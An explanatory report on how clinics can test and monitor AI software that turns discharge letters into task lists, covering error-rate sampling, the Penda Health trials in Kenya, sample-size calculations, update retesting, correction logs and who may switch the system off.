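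The clinic also has to count the wrong tasks that people act on, because it could do everything patients need and still carry out many useless or harmful tasks. Quality ratings cannot replace this count. In their meta-analysis of clinicians using language models, Wang and colleagues report that documentation improved while factual error rates remained at about 26 to 36 per cent.

### What 300 tasks without a dangerous error can show

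Suppose that clinicians check 300 proposed tasks and find no dangerous errors. If 1 per cent of the software's tasks were dangerous, the chance of getting such a clean sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or about 5 per cent. The clinic therefore can't confidently rule out a true rate of about 1 per cent. For a hospital group with 2,000 tasks a day, that would mean 20 dangerous errors a day.

When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives a good approximation of this upper limit:

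| Tasks checked without a dangerous error | Rate that is still possible | Dangerous errors at 2,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every five days |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit. But the calculation assumes errors are independent, and one outdated medication list can cause several wrong tasks. If the 300 tasks come from only 75 letters, they are weaker evidence of a low error rate than 300 independent tasks would be.

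The calculation also covers only the tasks on the list. To find out how often the software misses scans, the clinic needs letters that ask for scans, and these are uncommon. In CLIP, imaging made up 0.18 per cent of the training sentences, and a note had about 150 sentences, so

notes needed for 300 imaging sentences = 300 ÷ (150 × 0.0018) ≈ 1,100

The clinic can reduce this number by searching radiology reports for follow-up advice and testing the software on the letters of patients whose reports contain it. The clinic shouldn't treat the result as an average for all letters.

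### Silent mode and the reviewer test

Silent mode exposes the software to problems that a tidy collection of old letters may not include, such as scanned pages or a laboratory feed that stops overnight. Staff work as usual while the lists are hidden, so the clinic can also measure how many needed tasks they complete on time and use that as a baseline.

The people comparing the hidden AI task lists with the records may discover that nobody has arranged a scan that a patient needs. They can't leave the patient without it for the sake of the experiment, so the clinic needs a rule about whom they tell and how soon. They should record the omission before reporting it, because otherwise their intervention will make usual care look better than it is.

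In the reviewer test, the reviewers are the staff who will use the list. They work through past letters on the real screen at the pace of an ordinary day. The testers plant false tasks and remove needed ones, as in the routine vigilance checks, but each reviewer also handles some letters without a list for comparison.

A cheaper alternative, such as reference material, is also worth testing. In the lung cancer study, 250 physicians each planned treatment for nine cases: three alone, three with reference material from the AI's knowledge base and three with the AI itself. The AI improved their scores by 12.9 points compared with working alone, but by only 5.2 points compared with the reference material, so more than half of the gain was available without the AI. The scores measured how fully the plans met the experts' requirements, not whether patients would benefit. Several of the authors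 work for a company that helped develop the AI.

A cheaper alternative to an AI-generated task list could be a short checklist of pending results, changed medicines and unexpected findings. If the checklist alone prevents most omissions, the software may not be worth its cost and risks.

### Limited release and the trial in Kenya

In a limited release, some staff use the list for real patients while others work without it. Comparing the same staff before and after the launch gives weaker evidence, because staffing and the mix of patients may also change. Where nurses share an inbox, the clinic should assign whole teams to one group or the other. Otherwise the same nurses will handle tasks from both groups, and using the list may change how they treat all their patients.

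Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has taken part in three evaluations of AI Consult, an AI system that gives advice during visits but doesn't assign tasks to care roles. The evaluations are therefore more useful as examples of testing than for predicting how task lists will perform.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) audited 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get advice. A panel of physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8 per cent) and judged that clinicians had fully or partly adopted them in 67, an over-reliance rate of 58 per cent in real care. Follow-up reviews found no harm to patients from this advice. The AI also removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 records. An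 audit can't show whether patients did better than they would have without the AI.

The next version gave advice automatically, with green, yellow and red warnings. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covered 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the AI made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

A randomised trial then tested whether patients benefited (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). From April to July 2025, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that all of a clinician's patients were in the same group. It was also pragmatic, so clinicians worked under ordinary conditions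 and could ignore the advice. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the difference could have been due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. The raw and adjusted results probably differ because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The researchers estimate that the true effect is between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

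Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better with AI. Better plans may have made little difference to treatment failure because it was already rare. But clinicians without AI identified more patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes. This difference may be due to chance, because the researchers tested many outcomes without adjusting for their number. A clinic should still look for such gaps, since advice about one problem can distract clinicians from another.

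The experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They considered 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases and partly followed it in 573, and the experts judged their response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000. Clinicians in the earlier audit had often adopted harmful advice, but those in the trial seem to have passed up a lot of good advice. Testing reviewers only with planted errors would not reveal this second problem.

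An error in the record system's settings also gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the AI, which affected 45 visits. Before starting silent mode, a clinic should check that its staff can't see the output.

### Choosing an outcome the clinic can measure

The trial in Kenya was too small to compare rare harms. According to the researchers' simulations, detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. A clinic's own release will be far smaller than the trial, so the clinic has to choose its main outcome carefully.

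To compare two percentages, p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. Suppose the clinic hopes to raise the share of high-severity tasks completed on time from 80 to 90 per cent:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01 = 196 tasks

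If it instead hopes to reduce hospital readmissions from 20 to 19 per cent:

n = 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.154) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 24,600 patients

Both numbers need to be larger if the clinic randomises by clinician or team, because results under the same clinician or team tend to be similar. A clinic can realistically test for a change in on-time completion with a small release, but testing for a change in readmissions requires many hospitals working together.

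This difficulty helps explain why so few studies measure patient outcomes. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies from January 2015 to October 2025. Only four of the 26 studies on treatment decisions used patients' clinical outcomes. Eighty-eight studies concerned diagnosis, and just 11 concerned administrative work and documentation, the area most like task lists, where software drafts something for a person to check and sign. Only three of those 11 measured efficiency objectively.

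About 86 per cent of the 140 studies reported positive results, but each used its own measure, which could be speed or user satisfaction. The figure therefore doesn't show how often AI helps patients. Strong and colleagues also warn that efficiency figures can leave out verification work.

Other reviews vary in how often they found that AI tools had been tested on patient outcomes. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* included 11 studies, five of which reported patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found evaluations of patient outcomes for only three of the AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Companies led 32 of the 34 registered trials of FDA-cleared AI devices, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

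### What a published evaluation should report

Two reporting guidelines, DECIDE-AI and TRIPOD-LLM, can help a hospital judge a published study or question a vendor.

DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers early studies of AI decision support in live care. Researchers following it should describe the intended patients and users, how the system fitted into the users' work, the version used and any changes during the study. They should also report errors and malfunctions, how often users disagreed with the system, how usable it was and how users' performance changed with practice.

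TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers studies that develop or evaluate language models for health care, including studies without live patients. It lists details to report, such as the model's version, prompts and settings, and how people produced and checked the reference answers. A claim that software finds 90 per cent of tasks means much less if only one doctor wrote the reference answers or the vendor has since replaced the model.

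Neither guideline sets a pass mark. A team could report every item fully and still be describing software that misses one scan in five.

### Monitoring after launch

A system can get worse even if nobody changes the software. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* attributes this to changes in patients, clinical practice, coding and the data that other systems supply. If Mrs Pritchard's hospital moved scan results to a separate attachment, her clinic's software might stop finding them. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that overall accuracy can stay high while performance falls at one hospital or in one group of patients. A clinic should therefore break down its results by the hospital that sent the letter, the patient group and the type of task.

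Suppose the clinic checks 100 randomly chosen approved tasks against the records each month. About 2 per cent have been wrong in the past, and the clinic will investigate if it finds six or more errors.

| True error rate | Chance of six or more errors in a month |
|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 1.5% |
| 6% (three times as many) | 56% |

If the error rate triples, the clinic has an 81 per cent chance of noticing within two months. The clinic should investigate any serious incident at once, without waiting for the monthly count. It also needs to read some complete letters each month to look for missing tasks.

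It is unclear how many hospitals do anything like this. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies. Nearly all the studies had involved doctors in development and testing, but none described a formal way for clinicians to oversee the AI after launch. The article doesn't name the review, and hospitals may do monitoring that researchers don't mention. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) also found little direct evidence on monitoring in live use, and much of what it found came from radiology and high-income countries.

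### When an update requires a new test

Holly Wiberg, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026*, notes that developers frequently revise systems based on language models. An update can fix some errors and introduce others, so the clinic should keep the letters and answer key from its retrospective comparison and run every new version on them. In this made-up example, both versions process letters with 1,000 needed tasks:

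| | New version finds the task | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version found it | 885 | 15 |
| Old version missed it | 25 | 75 |

Recall has risen from 90 to 91 per cent. The new version finds 25 tasks that the old one missed, but misses 15 that the old one found. If most of those 15 are follow-up scans and most of the 25 are reminders, the clinic shouldn't install the update.

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends reassessment in proportion to the change, whether it affects the software version, the incoming data, the patients or the workflow. For a task list, this might mean:

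| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New wording in the prompt or a routing rule | The saved letters |
| New model or new source of records | The saved letters, then silent mode alongside the current version |
| New review screen or care role | The saved letters and the reviewer test |
| New kind of patient, or permission to act without approval | All the stages |

The contract should require the vendor to announce updates in advance and let the clinic keep the old version until it has finished testing the new one. The clinic should also replace some of the saved letters from time to time, so the developer can't gradually tune the software to them.

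Kallur reports that under the American Medical Association's framework, AI has to keep demonstrating good performance to keep its authority. A clinic that has let the software book appointments without approval could therefore require approval again for a new version until that version has been shown to perform well.

### How to log corrections

A deleted task tells the clinic little unless it knows why the reviewer deleted it. The task may have been wrong, or somebody may already have done it. A log entry for Mrs Pritchard's clotting test could look like this:

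| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | The model, prompt and routing rules in use that day |
| Original proposal | "Check clotting for warfarin", sent to a doctor |
| Source | A medication list from before the admission |
| Decision | Rejected by a doctor |
| Reason, from a short menu | Outdated |
| Follow-up | A nurse corrected the medication list |

The log should also include tasks that reviewers add, since these may be the only sign that the software missed something. If a reviewer changes a due date, the log should keep both dates. Recording a reason for the change, such as "personal preference", helps separate harmless edits from corrections.

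*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording enough to reconstruct what happened, without documenting everything defensively. Similarly, *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026), an article by the British law firm Weightmans, says that an investigation after a death may require a hospital to establish which version of the system was running and how it influenced a decision, months or years later.

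Someone also has to read the log. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* warns that users' feedback may not reach the people with the authority to change the system. One person could review the corrections every week, look for patterns and tell staff what has changed as a result. But the log contains only the errors people noticed, so it can't replace the monthly random sample.

### Who can switch it off

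Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls it an "accountability vacuum" when nobody is clearly responsible for tasks such as monitoring and correcting clinical AI. To avoid this, *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a named clinical owner, supported by a group with clinical, technical, safety and legal expertise. The vendor can provide information and updates, but the institution remains responsible for authorising and overseeing the system.

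The owner should be able to switch the system off without asking the vendor, waiting for a committee or proving harm. At night, the duty manager should have the same power. Turning the system back on should require more evidence, including an explanation of the fault and a successful test of the repair.

Switching the software off can also harm patients. If doctors have stopped reading discharge letters closely, nobody may notice the tasks in letters that arrive during the shutdown. The clinic needs a written plan for who will read those letters, and it should practise the plan in advance. Existing reminders and pended orders must stay visible after the shutdown. It helps if staff can disable one function, such as booking, or return to the previous version without losing the rest of the list.

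### What a small hospital can afford

Most of the cost of testing is people's time. In the Kenyan trial, the language model cost about four US cents per patient. By contrast, if three clinicians each spend six minutes per letter writing an answer key for 200 letters, they will spend 60 hours in total, plus the time needed to resolve their disagreements.

Larger organisations find this difficult too. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 American health care leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations that had deployed outside vendors' tools, 92 per cent had evaluated them. But only 44 per cent of the leaders reported having a dedicated testing environment, and 11 of the 27 cited limited resources, budget, time or talent.

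Small hospitals can share much of the work by assembling a set of letters with the names removed, writing one answer key and testing each update together. The vendor could pay for this, provided the hospitals choose the letters and keep the answer key to themselves.

Each hospital would still have to test its own data feeds, routing rules and staff, but a small test can find common faults. If a problem affects one letter in ten, the chance that it appears at least once in 50 letters is

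1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5 per cent

For a problem that affects one letter in 1,000, the chance is only 5 per cent. The shared test is therefore better for finding rare dangers. It can't replace the local test, because good results from nine hospitals could hide a broken laboratory feed at the tenth.

A hospital that can't spare anyone to check a monthly sample or read the log shouldn't let the software place orders or book appointments by itself. It could still use the software to highlight sentences that seem to call for action, while its doctors read the whole letter and write the tasks themselves.
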